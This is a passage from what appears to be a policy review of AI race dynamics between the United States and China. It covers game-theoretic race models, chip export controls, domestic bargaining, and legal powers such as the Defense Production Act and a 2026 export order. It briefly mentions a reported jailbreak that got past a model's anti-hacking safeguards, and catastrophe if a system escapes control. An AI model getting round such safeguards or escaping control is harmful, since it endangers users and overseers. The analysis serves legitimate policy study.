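In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each firm sees its rival's progress perfectly and both know that the other is rational, they never race until disaster is certain. If they get only very unreliable news of each other, they may race to that point, because neither will stop first when it cannot count on its rival to notice in time and stop too.

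In the paper's next case, each firm fears that its rival may be irrational and never stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is intermediate, the firms may stop at once or race until disaster. If trust is high, doubling the odds that each firm is rational cuts the chance that two rational firms race forever to roughly a quarter of what it was.

### When somebody is about to deploy

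*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) examines the last moments of a race between two states. In this race, the first state to deploy AGI takes nearly the whole prize, but both suffer the same catastrophe if the system escapes control.

Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, and has an 80 percent chance of being safe. Deploying it reduces a state's payoff by 10, and a catastrophe reduces each state's payoff by 1,000. A state that deploys first expects 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 − 10 = −130. If it lets its rival deploy, it expects −200. It therefore deploys, although it expects to be worse off than if AGI had never existed.

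The expected harm from catastrophe, 200, is in both sums, so it cancels out. Each state therefore deploys as soon as AGI is worth more than 10/0.8, or 12.5, however bad the catastrophe would be. A state without a rival would wait until AGI was worth more than 262.5. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. If the harm doubles, the top of the range rises to 512.5 and the bottom stays at 12.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which states deploy at an expected loss.

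Under nuclear deterrence, a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, but waiting offers no such protection in Tan's race. The more destructive a nuclear war would be, the more a state would need to gain to justify striking first.

A state that trusts its own developers more than its rival's has an extra reason to be first, and in Tan's model even a small difference in trust matters. If a state thinks its own system is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's 79 percent, the value at which it deploys falls from 12.5 to zero. This is because a one-point difference in the chance of a catastrophe, with the loss set at 1,000, is worth 10, which covers the whole cost of deployment. Tan infers that the governments most afraid of AI have the strongest incentive to deploy early if they also distrust their rivals' precautions.

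All of this assumes that the rival will deploy now if the state does not. If both waited, each would get 0 in the example, far better than −130. Tan acknowledges that the RAND model, in which greater danger can support restraint, describes the choice before a race begins, while his own describes a race already under way. His model also makes AGI safer the longer researchers work on it, but it compares the two states' payoffs at a single moment, so it leaves the benefit of another year of research out of the decision. He leaves the value of waiting to future work. The cancellation explains why neither state would give way at the end of a race, but it does not show that two governments that still had years to act would let the race get that far.

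Tan expects better monitoring to help early in a race but do harm late. A leader that can see that its rival is years from AGI has no reason to hurry and can judge deployment on its merits. But a laggard that sees that the leader is almost ready may deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. The apparent conflict with Fudenberg and Koh's case for transparency arises because their firms never face a final moment at which one of them loses everything. Early transparency helps in both models, which differ only on what happens near the end of a race.

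Tan thinks a limited disaster would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, an accident that convinced both firms that the hazard was 0.08 instead of 0.03 would make pacing possible, though they might still race.

Changing the prize works better in Tan's model. If a treaty required the winner to give the loser a share of the gains, deploying first would be less attractive and losing less frightening. In the example, the loser's share would have to be about 49 percent before states waited as long as was best for them collectively. Few governments that thought they were winning would sign such a treaty, and the loser would have to trust the winner to share the gains once it had become far more powerful.

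### The prize and the shared danger

Competitors hurry because speed improves their chance of winning and because each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. These two reasons are easy to confuse, but Gan estimates how much each contributes in his model of three AI companies racing to build AI that surpasses human scientists.

Gan asks how much safer a one-month delay would have to make the industry for a company to accept it. A racing company would need the delay to cut the cumulative hazard, the hazard added up over the whole period, by 0.083. Of this, 0.0025 comes from ordinary impatience, 0.005 from ignoring the danger to the other two companies, and 0.075 from the contest for commercial leadership, in which a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. If the three companies chose a common pace to maximise their joint value, a reduction of 0.0025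 would be enough.

If speed no longer affected who won, the companies would take 55 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 percent, even though each company still ignored the danger to the others. A common rule on research would lower that chance to 6 percent if safety research stayed at 5 percent of their chips, so removing the contest brings most of the benefit of a common rule.

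The contest seems to matter less if each company first has to count all the danger from its own research, because that change alone cuts the risk from 75 to 33 percent and leaves less for ending the contest to remove. Averaged over both orders of the two changes, the contest accounts for about 65 percent of the difference between racing and a common rule. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, the contest's share falls to 44 percent. These figures partly reflect Gan's choice to set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would devote half their chips to research. They provide better support for the claim that both causes matter than for any exact division between them.

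Restraint by one company lowers the risk much less than a rule that applies to all three. If one company almost stops its capability research, the other two cut the share of their chips they use for such research from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is about a quarter of what a common rule achieves.

In Gan's model, companies choose their research effort only once, but the danger is not spread evenly over the 18 months. The last three months account for half of the gain in capability and three quarters of the danger. The model therefore can't show whether real companies would speed through the early part and slow down before the most dangerous part, or find the prize hardest to resist at that point.

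It does identify one arrangement that would remove both reasons to hurry without a rule on speed. If every company published its discoveries at once, no company could get ahead, and each company's research would affect the common danger and everyone's progress in the same proportion. The companies would then slow to the pace that the common rule would set. In practice, they would publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign rivals would read whatever they published.

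### Sharing knowledge with a laggard

A rival state can learn from research published inside another country, which undermines publication there but could be the basis of a bargain between the two states. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader gives a laggard some of its discoveries, and the laggard agrees in return not to pursue the most dangerous technology. They take the idea from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which offers help with civilian nuclear power to states that forgo the bomb.

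The leader could not credibly promise to keep paying a laggard to stay out of the race. Suppose a laggard can mount a serious challenge only while it is less than three years behind. It is one year behind when it agrees to stop in return for annual payments. After two years the gap has grown to three, so the laggard can no longer threaten to race and the leader has no reason to pay again. The laggard can foresee this and rejects the deal. A single large payment in advance also fails, because the laggard can take the money and go on racing.

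If the leader shares its results each year, the gap stays small enough that the laggard could resume the race if the sharing stopped. The leader knows this, so it keeps sharing. The two sides also avoid paying twice for the same discoveries, and the laggard avoids repeating the leader's mistakes because it receives technology the leader has already tested.

Whether such a bargain is possible depends on the size of the gap. When ordinary AI advances bring little benefit, a leader can persuade a laggard to stay out if the laggard is far enough behind. When those advances are valuable and the stakes of being first are high, a laggard that is far behind cannot force the leader to share anything. A laggard that is almost level may refuse a bargain, presumably because it has too good a chance of winning. Under some conditions, a bargain works only while the gap is neither too large nor too small,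 and a race could pass through that stage before the governments are ready to negotiate.

The two sides do not need to observe each other perfectly. Stafford and Trager argue that a leader usually can't hide a discovery without giving up the money it could make by turning it into products. That argument is weaker for AI that does AI research, since a developer could use a hidden system to build a better one without selling anything.

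Deciding what to share is also difficult. Stafford and Trager assume that both sides agree on what counts as a unit of research, and suggest that the leader might hand over all its results up to a certain date. But a method that makes a medical model cheaper to train may also bring AGI closer, so the shared research could help the laggard break its promise. The bargain would also require the United States to give research to a rival from which it now withholds chips. In their preliminary paper, Stafford and Trager find that such a bargain can hold under certain conditions, but they do not estimate how often those conditions occur.

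## State resources and the capacity to direct them

Most models of a race sum up each state's strength in one number. That number represents chips, data centres, electricity, money and researchers. Companies own or employ most of these, and what a government can do with them depends on its state capacity, meaning its ability to make its agencies, companies and citizens carry out its decisions.

### What the United States and China have

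The table compares the two countries' main resources. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated the chip figures. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports Goldman Sachs's forecast of capital spending. The private investment figures come from Fortune (2026), and the electricity comparison comes from *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (Qian).

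| Resource | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing power from the leading chip designer, 2026 | 23 million H100-equivalents (Nvidia) | 0.88 million H100-equivalents (Huawei) |
| Capital spending by the largest technology companies, 2026 | $764 billion | $102 billion |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Electricity generation | About half of China's | About twice America's |

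Neither chip figure measures a whole country's computing power, because Nvidia sells abroad and Chinese companies buy, rent and smuggle American chips. Huawei makes about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia, and each is far less powerful. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei has only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

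Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips working together, so the size of individual data centres matters too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) estimates that Huawei's centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

China's advantage in electricity currently helps it little in AI. Industry uses almost two thirds of the country's supply, and Qian argues that spare power cannot make up for missing chips. The United States is short of power rather than chips. Fortune reports that decades of underinvestment have weakened the American grid, and Goldman Sachs expects the grid to hold back AI growth.

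The private investment figures leave out Chinese government guidance funds, through which the state invests in companies. Chatham House expected China's AI investment to reach $98 billion in 2025, about eight times the private figure. State money and large companies' spending on their own data centres probably explain much of the difference, but these totals do not show how much of the investment is public. Chinese developers also have less income to spend, with the six leading ones together earning about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

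More than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degree in China, but many work for American institutions. Qian reports that of 100 Chinese-born researchers in one study who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 still were in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much and have fewer chips for experiments. If the US government drove these researchers away, for example by treating them all as possible spies, it would weaken American laboratories and strengthen China's.

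These advantages have given the United States a modest lead in models. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank whose analysis Heffernan reports, estimates that America's roughly 16-fold advantage in training compute would by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. It thinks distillation of American models cuts that lead to about six and a half months.

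Other estimates differ. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at two to three months. Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, thinks the gap may be widening because American companies keep many of their models private, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Public tests cannot resolve the disagreement because they cover only models that outsiders can use.

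### How a lead changes incentives

Dario Amodei treats a lead as time available for caution. In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Qian quotes, he writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies are ahead. If the American lead is six and a half months and China's speed does not change, the United States could develop AI at half speed for 13 months before China caught up. A 24-month lead would allow four years.

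An American slowdown would probably slow China too, because Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to copy. 80,000 Hours argues that China keeps up only with American help, which weakens the claim that an American slowdown would give China the lead.

The same lead can also be a reason to hurry. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". A government that thinks it is close to a decisive advantage may prefer to reach it quickly rather than use its lead to allow time for testing. Both sides become more fearful when they are nearly level, because a few months of extra effort could change who wins.

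Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would allow a slowdown, and nobody had a clear answer. Without a figure agreed in advance, officials can respond to every proposal to slow down by saying the country must first get further ahead.

Expectations about future resources also affect whether states race or cooperate. If American planners believe that China will solve its chip shortage after 2030 and will still have more electricity than the United States, they have a reason to develop advanced AI early, while China has a reason to favour delay. Even if China sincerely proposed a pause for safety, the United States could reasonably suspect it of seeking time to catch up.

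### Chip controls from 2022 to 2026

A state that controls a scarce input can slow a rival's AI development without speeding up its own. The United States can do this with advanced chips because American companies design over 95 percent of the world's specialised AI processors, according to Bug's *Globalna AI računalna središta*. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that Washington's real target is the advanced AI that these chips make possible.

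The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued the first broad rule on 7 October 2022. It covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, and BIS revised it a year later (BIS, 2023). Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries.

The United States then both tightened and loosened its export controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule extended licensing to the whole world (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). Four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule's new requirements. In November, BIS (2025) suspended for a year a separate rule on the affiliates of blacklisted companies. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy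 for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials judge applications to export certain chips, and Nvidia's H200 is now the best chip China may buy.

Chinese companies could still rent chips that they could not buy. For example, engineers in Beijing could use the internet to run models on chips owned by a data centre in Malaysia. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips made up about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026, and a third of the compute it could use to train its most advanced models.

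The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted Chinese companies' remote access to US AI chips abroad on 16 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to supply any overseas data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 750 H100s' worth of computing power. They also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the US and the exporter reports the shipment. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get licences, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

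### Whether the controls buy time

ChinaTalk estimates that, by the end of 2028, the rule would delay the growth of China's most useful compute by a little over a month for each tenth of the country's rented compute it stops. Stopping half would give the United States somewhat more than five extra months. The delay in Chinese models would probably be shorter, because Chinese developers can also copy or steal American models.

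Enforcement may fall well short of that. The rule exempts compute used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for an app, and BIS has to judge which customers qualify. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total compute.

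Anthropic argues that closing these gaps and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would profit from this policy. However, Epoch AI's production estimates support the claim that China cannot soon replace the chips it loses.

The main objection to export controls is that, as Brookings notes, they give Chinese policymakers an incentive to build a fully self-reliant chip supply chain. If China no longer needed American chips, future controls could not constrain it, including any that Washington might want to use to enforce an agreement.

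The Institute for Progress replies that Beijing will support its own chipmakers whatever Washington does, so American sales would add to China's compute without weakening Huawei. Events since January 2026 partly support this. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while they tried to build their own chips, according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne. But Beijing made that choice after more than three years of US export controls, and might have chosen differently without them.

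The controls probably slow China's growth in compute this decade. Whether that makes AI safer depends on how the United States uses the extra time, and the Trump administration has said it will not slow down. The controls may also make China more afraid of losing, since they show how the United States uses an advantage it has. BIS issued the November rule as Trump set out to meet Xi. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that he often threatens or punishes Beijing over technology before such meetings. If Chinese leaders see the controls as a bargaining tool, they may discount American talk of shared safety.

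### What Beijing is aiming at

Most public evidence suggests that China's government cares more about using AI widely than about reaching AGI first. In testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan described national programmes that aim to bring AI into factories, hospitals, laboratories and public services. Luong (2026) argues in *Two Loops* that Chinese developers serve the same goal by publishing their models for anyone to use, because more users lead to more improvements, which attract more users.

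China's plans for its data centres also suggest a focus on adoption. An official of a Chinese industry institute expects running finished models to take up 85 percent of the country's AI computing capacity, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ* (2026). The country has 52 AI computing centres with more than 10,000 chips each. A government trying to reach AGI quickly would be more likely to gather its scarce chips in a few places for training. This evidence is only suggestive, however, because a leading laboratory also needs many chips to run its models and could use thousands of copies for AI research.

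The Jamestown Foundation (2025) disagrees with the emphasis on adoption. It finds references to AGI in local programmes from 2020 onwards and AGI-linked targets in the national "AI+" plan of August 2025, and concludes that Beijing treats research breakthroughs and wide use as goals that support each other. Some Chinese companies want AGI. Zhang Peng, who runs the developer Z.ai, describes a system that would learn by acting in the world through a robotic body, according to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*.

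Public documents cannot rule out a secret programme, because a government that had one would still discuss civilian uses of AI, such as in hospitals and factories. Suppose an analyst initially sees a 20 percent chance that China has such a programme, and thinks its public record would have a 95 percent chance of looking as it does if there were no programme and a 60 percent chance if there were one. The record should then lower the analyst's estimate only to about 14 percent. Signs that are harder to fake, such as chips disappearing from commercial use or well-known researchers no longer publishing, would justify a larger change.

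China could also change its aims. The chips, engineers and power stations it acquires for AI adoption would be useful in a race to AGI, so its present aims are a poor guide to what it would do if it believed the United States was about to win.

### Bargaining abroad and at home

Leaders who want an agreement with a rival also need support for it at home. The political scientist Robert Putnam analysed this in a 1988 article, *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*, as a two-level game in which a leader bargains with a foreign government on one level and with legislators, agencies, companies and voters on the other. Putnam called the agreements that would win enough support at home the leader's win-set. Two governments can make a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap.

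Suppose the United States is ahead of China in AI, and the two are negotiating how long developers must test a model before using it. A shared delay hurts the leader more, so American companies and legislators will accept at most four months, while Chinese officials think a deal is worthwhile only if it requires at least three. Any period from three to four months would satisfy both sides. If American companies then persuade Congress to accept no more than two months, no deal is possible, even if both presidents want one.

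A small win-set can also strengthen a negotiator. A president who would personally accept six months can point to Congress and refuse to go above four. The tactic fails if the other side doubts that Congress is so strict, or if the other side's own supporters demand at least five.

Putnam distinguished leaders who choose to break a promise from those who cannot get their own side to carry it out, and called the second case involuntary defection. American chip policy shows how involuntary defection could happen. According to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports*, Senator Maria Cantwell asked why the Commerce Department had not acted on a classified warning in May 2026 about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the November rule, but Commerce has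 to enforce it. If Trump promised Xi a limit on AI development, he would depend on similar agencies to apply it, and if they failed to, Beijing might not be able to tell whether the agencies had obstructed him or he had acted in bad faith.

Companies want different foreign policies. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia has long argued that selling more chips to China would benefit the United States. According to ChinaTalk, Huang resigned in November during the Megaspeed scandal, but Trump soon pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate him. Anthropic, which buys chips and competes with Chinese models, wants tighter controls.

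Amodei's call for pacing shows how domestic and international bargaining can work against each other. He wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down. Tighter chip controls may win over Americans who fear China and would otherwise oppose a slowdown. But the same controls give Beijing less reason to trust an American proposal, so they may shrink the range of agreements China would accept.

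The White House Accord of September 2026 was easier to arrange because it needed only the president and six companies and did not limit the speed of development. Each company could therefore sign without fear of falling behind. The accord suggests what companies will agree to voluntarily, but it does not show that they would have blocked a speed limit, because Trump did not want one either. Amodei and Altman have called for a slower pace, but a rival that ignores them can take their customers. Employees who want more caution have some influence because skilled researchers are hard to replace, but they have less if those who leave join a faster competitor.

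Companies' influence is easier to measure in Brussels, where Chatham House reports that the digital industry's spending on lobbying rose by more than half in four years, to $175 million in 2025. Companies have the most influence when a government sees their success as its own. France and Germany successfully pressed for weaker rules on the most general AI models in the EU's AI Act because they worried about competitiveness.

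The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 changed which politicians have a say in American AI policy. Voters chose the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate, where 34 of the 100 members can block a treaty. The elections may matter less for chip controls, since politicians of both parties had already criticised Huang for wanting looser ones. A treaty that slowed American companies would need support from many of the same politicians.

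Chinese leaders also face domestic pressures, although they don't face competitive elections. Chinese AI developers want the best chips they can get, while Chinese chipmakers gain when Beijing steers orders to them. Developers also want to keep publishing their models. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), their leaders said the government had not pressed them to stop, but Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions on the most advanced models. Outsiders see little of these disputes, so American negotiators may find it hard to judge which commitments Xi could carry out.

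### States without leading developers

Most governments have to deal with AI that other countries build. Only 33 countries had data centres for AI, and 24 had the kind needed to train advanced models, according to an Oxford study that Bug reported in 2025.

A government can try to build its own systems, but matching a leading developer is very expensive. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Adapting a published Chinese model is cheaper. Luong counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. This saves a government the cost of training, but it still depends on someone else to publish the next version, and both Beijing and Washington have discussed restricting Chinese models.

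A state can instead side with one of the powers. According to Chatham House, the US-led Pax Silica offers partners cooperation on supply chains in return for economic advantage, with little mention of democratic values. China has launched an AI organisation in Shanghai with 29 founding members, none of them a major Western democracy, and offers developing countries infrastructure and training.

Malaysia benefits from staying between the United States and China, but doing so also carries risk. Three sites in its state of Johor hold about 94 percent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at data centres linked to Chinese customers. Malaysia earns income from this Chinese demand, but the centres need American chips, and the United States has threatened import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion of its rules. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres would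 have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. This information could help the United States enforce its controls, and could one day help outsiders check an agreement that covered both the United States and China.

Smaller states could also act together, which would help most if they controlled something the leading powers could not replace. Suppose five countries supply all the spare data-centre capacity that a developer needs, and agree to refuse any company that fails a safety test. If one country breaks the agreement, it gets the whole contract, so each has a reason to break it first. The agreement will last only if its members value safer AI, or each other's future cooperation, more than that contract. Chatham House finds that worry about access to advanced AI has already made smaller states less willing to support strict rules.

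## Legal powers over people and companies

Private companies and their employees hold most of what a race to AGI requires, so a government can speed up, hide or stop AI development only as far as it can direct these companies and people. A government that can force companies to work for it can race faster. It can also hide its progress if it can impose secrecy, and a rival that cannot see this progress may assume the worst. A government's promise to stop is credible only if it has the power to stop its own developers. But it could use that same power to cheat, by publicly closing most laboratories and secretly ordering one to continue.

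### Forcing a company to supply its technology

The main American law for compelling companies is the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets the president require a company to accept government orders and fill them ahead of its other work. The president can also direct scarce materials to national defence, subsidise new production and demand information from industry. In 2023 President Joe Biden used the Act to make developers of the largest models report their training plans and safety tests, a requirement that Trump cancelled in January 2025.

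In February 2026 the Trump administration threatened to go much further by using the Act to compel Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's contract terms. Anthropic's military contract barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI contracts to permit any lawful use. On 24 February he gave Amodei until that Friday to accept. According to DW, Amodei replied that, as far as the company knew, the two restrictions had not held back the armed forces' use of its models. Lawfare reports that by Friday the administration had apparently dropped the threat and chosen instead to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Trump also told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools, and the company sued the Pentagon.

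So no court decided whether the Act reaches that far. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the answer depends on what the government demands. An order to deliver the version of Claude that Anthropic already sells to the government before other customers would resemble a wartime order for steel. An order to retrain Claude without its restrictions would require a product that Anthropic does not make, which is harder to fit into a law about prioritizing orders. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) call the threat, which came from an administration that had promised to deregulate, probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history.

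Hegseth wanted control over how the military used a model, but a president could use the same Act to speed up development, for example by moving a cloud company's chips from commercial customers to a government project. Such orders might backfire. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reports that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the Act against American companies would destroy its bipartisan support and weaken the country against China. When the threat failed, the government cut itself off from a leading American developer.

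### Keeping knowledge secret

The strictest American secrecy law covers nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, all data on designing or making atomic weapons, or on producing the material for them, are "Restricted Data" unless the government declassifies them. A private physicist who works out a bomb design may not publish it, even if she has never seen a government document. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The Act does not cover AI methods, though a model that could design a nuclear weapon might itself contain Restricted Data.

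The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers other technologies, but only when someone applies for a patent. If a defence agency concludes that publishing the application would harm national security, the Patent Office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The office can renew the order every year, and the inventor can claim compensation. A company that never applies for a patent on its training method avoids the law, and AI developers often prefer to keep their best methods as trade secrets.

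The Constitution limits the government's power to stop people from publishing. In March 1979, in *United States v. The Progressive*, the government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop a political magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had used public sources and interviews. American courts almost never block publication in advance, and in 1971 the Supreme Court had let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Judge Robert Warren still blocked Morland's article, reasoning that nobody could undo a mistake that helped spread hydrogen bombs. In September a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, so the government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November. No higher court ruled on whether Congress can make privately discovered knowledge secret.

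A court might suppress an AI discovery if the government could show that it was as dangerous as a hydrogen bomb design. But suppression works only until somebody else makes the same discovery, which could happen within months when several laboratories are pursuing the same ideas.

These constitutional limits do little to make AI development visible to rivals, because they protect people who want to publish, but companies can choose not to. A government that wants a secret project can pay for it and have the staff sign secrecy agreements, without censoring anyone.

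### Foreign staff and the suspension of June 2026

American export law also applies inside the country. Under the "deemed export" rule, an employer who shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign citizen in the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's home country, and may need a licence. The rule exempts permanent residents and does not apply to published information.

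On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers on finished AI models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

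The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with hacking. The company replied that the technique had exposed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, and the government never published its evidence.

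Commerce eased the restrictions on Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the rest on 30 June. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that, in return, Anthropic promised to address security risks and work with the government on standards for future models. The episode also affected OpenAI, which limited its release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request.

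The order showed that Washington could halt the release of a leading model within hours, without a new law or a public hearing. It did not stop development, since Anthropic's American employees could still use the models and train their successors. An export order is also poorly suited to keeping a promise to China, because it restricts what foreigners receive but not what American citizens build at home. Its legal basis is uncertain too. Customers who use a model over the internet receive its answers but not its code or weights, and Ghaffary and Eastland note doubts about whether export controls can regulate such access.

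NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that critics complained the shutdown gave Chinese developers valuable time. The loss was probably small. Even if the order had stopped research as well as sales, 18 days is less than a tenth of the seven-month average lead that Epoch AI found. The shutdown may do more harm later if foreign researchers conclude that the government could bar them from their own work without warning.

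Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Such a process would also help states coordinate, because a rival can judge a published rule more easily than a private letter.

### Chinese powers over companies and researchers

Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. Other articles let intelligence officers question people, inspect files and requisition buildings and communications equipment. The authorities can prosecute people who obstruct this work or detain them for up to 15 days. The law also requires the agencies to respect human rights and lets people report abuses. A 2018 amendment left the law in force.

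The duty concerns intelligence work, so the law does not by itself let the Chinese government order a company to build AGI faster. The law matters more for cooperation, because if an American and a Chinese laboratory shared a dangerous test result, the Chinese laboratory could not credibly promise to keep it from its government. American companies can make only a somewhat stronger promise, since the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government compel communications companies to hand over foreigners' messages, though a company can challenge the order in court.

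China also restricts some of its AI researchers' travel. Under a regulation in force since 15 September 2026, ministries can bar a citizen who has broken export-control or technology-trade rules from leaving the country if the violation may endanger industrial or technological security. The translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives no maximum length for this ban, although bans on the regulation's other grounds last from six months to three years. The authorities must give written reasons, except where doing so could affect matters such as national security or a criminal investigation. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, says in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that only actual cases will show outsiders how widely Beijing applies the rules.

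Reported practice goes beyond this regulation. In May, The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* cited unnamed people who said some founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed approval to travel abroad. Officials chose them for their importance to the country and did not accuse them of any violation. By September the requirement covered some spouses and children, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). But the lawyers Song and Guan (2026) read the regulation as forbidding exit bans based only on a person's occupation or employer. If both accounts are right, the approval requirement rests on some other authority, perhaps an informal one that the people affected cannot easily challenge.

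Beijing can also stop foreign buyers from acquiring a company. Manus, a company founded by a Chinese team, moved its headquarters to Singapore and cut its staff in China before Meta agreed to buy it for more than $2 billion. On 27 April 2026, China's planning agency prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, infers that regulators looked beyond the company's location to the origins of its technology, people and data. He compares the Chinese review with that of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, whose reviews can also end with a deal cleared, cleared with conditions, or blocked. The Chinese review can take up to 105 working days, or longer in special cases.

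The travel limits and the Manus decision both keep knowledge in China, which protects its position in a race but doesn't make its laboratories faster, and may eventually slow them down. An engineer who hopes to work abroad has a reason to leave before becoming important enough to need permission, and a Chinese researcher in California has a reason not to return. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, said in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* that returning home may now be a one-way journey. Fewer trips would also mean fewer informal meetings where Chinese and foreign scientists discuss safety.

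### Qian Xuesen

The scientist Qian Xuesen came to the United States from China in 1935, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and advised the American armed forces on rockets. In 1950 officials withdrew his security clearance because they suspected that he had been a communist. When he tried to leave for China, they seized his papers and detained him for about two weeks. The government then ordered his deportation but kept him in the country for five years so that his knowledge would go out of date. It let him go in 1955, during talks over Americans held in China.

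Qian went on to lead China's missile programme, which in 1966 test-fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead. Dan Kimball, a former US Navy secretary who had tried to keep Qian in the country, called his treatment the stupidest thing the United States had ever done. China would probably have built missiles without Qian, since the Soviet Union supplied designs and engineers in the late 1950s, but it would have lacked an experienced leader when Soviet help ended.

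Qian's knowledge of particular American rockets became dated during those five years, but he could still organise research, which was what China needed most. AI researchers' skills are also likely to outlast their knowledge of particular techniques. A training method from 2021 would be of little use to a laboratory today, while somebody who has learned to choose promising experiments could still help it greatly. Keeping such a person idle wastes a scarce skill, and sending her away gives it to the rival. The United States would have done better to let Qian keep working unless it had strong evidence against him. Letting such people work carries a risk of espionage, but a government can reduce it by limiting what each person sees instead of excluding everyone of one nationality.

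### Duties on developers

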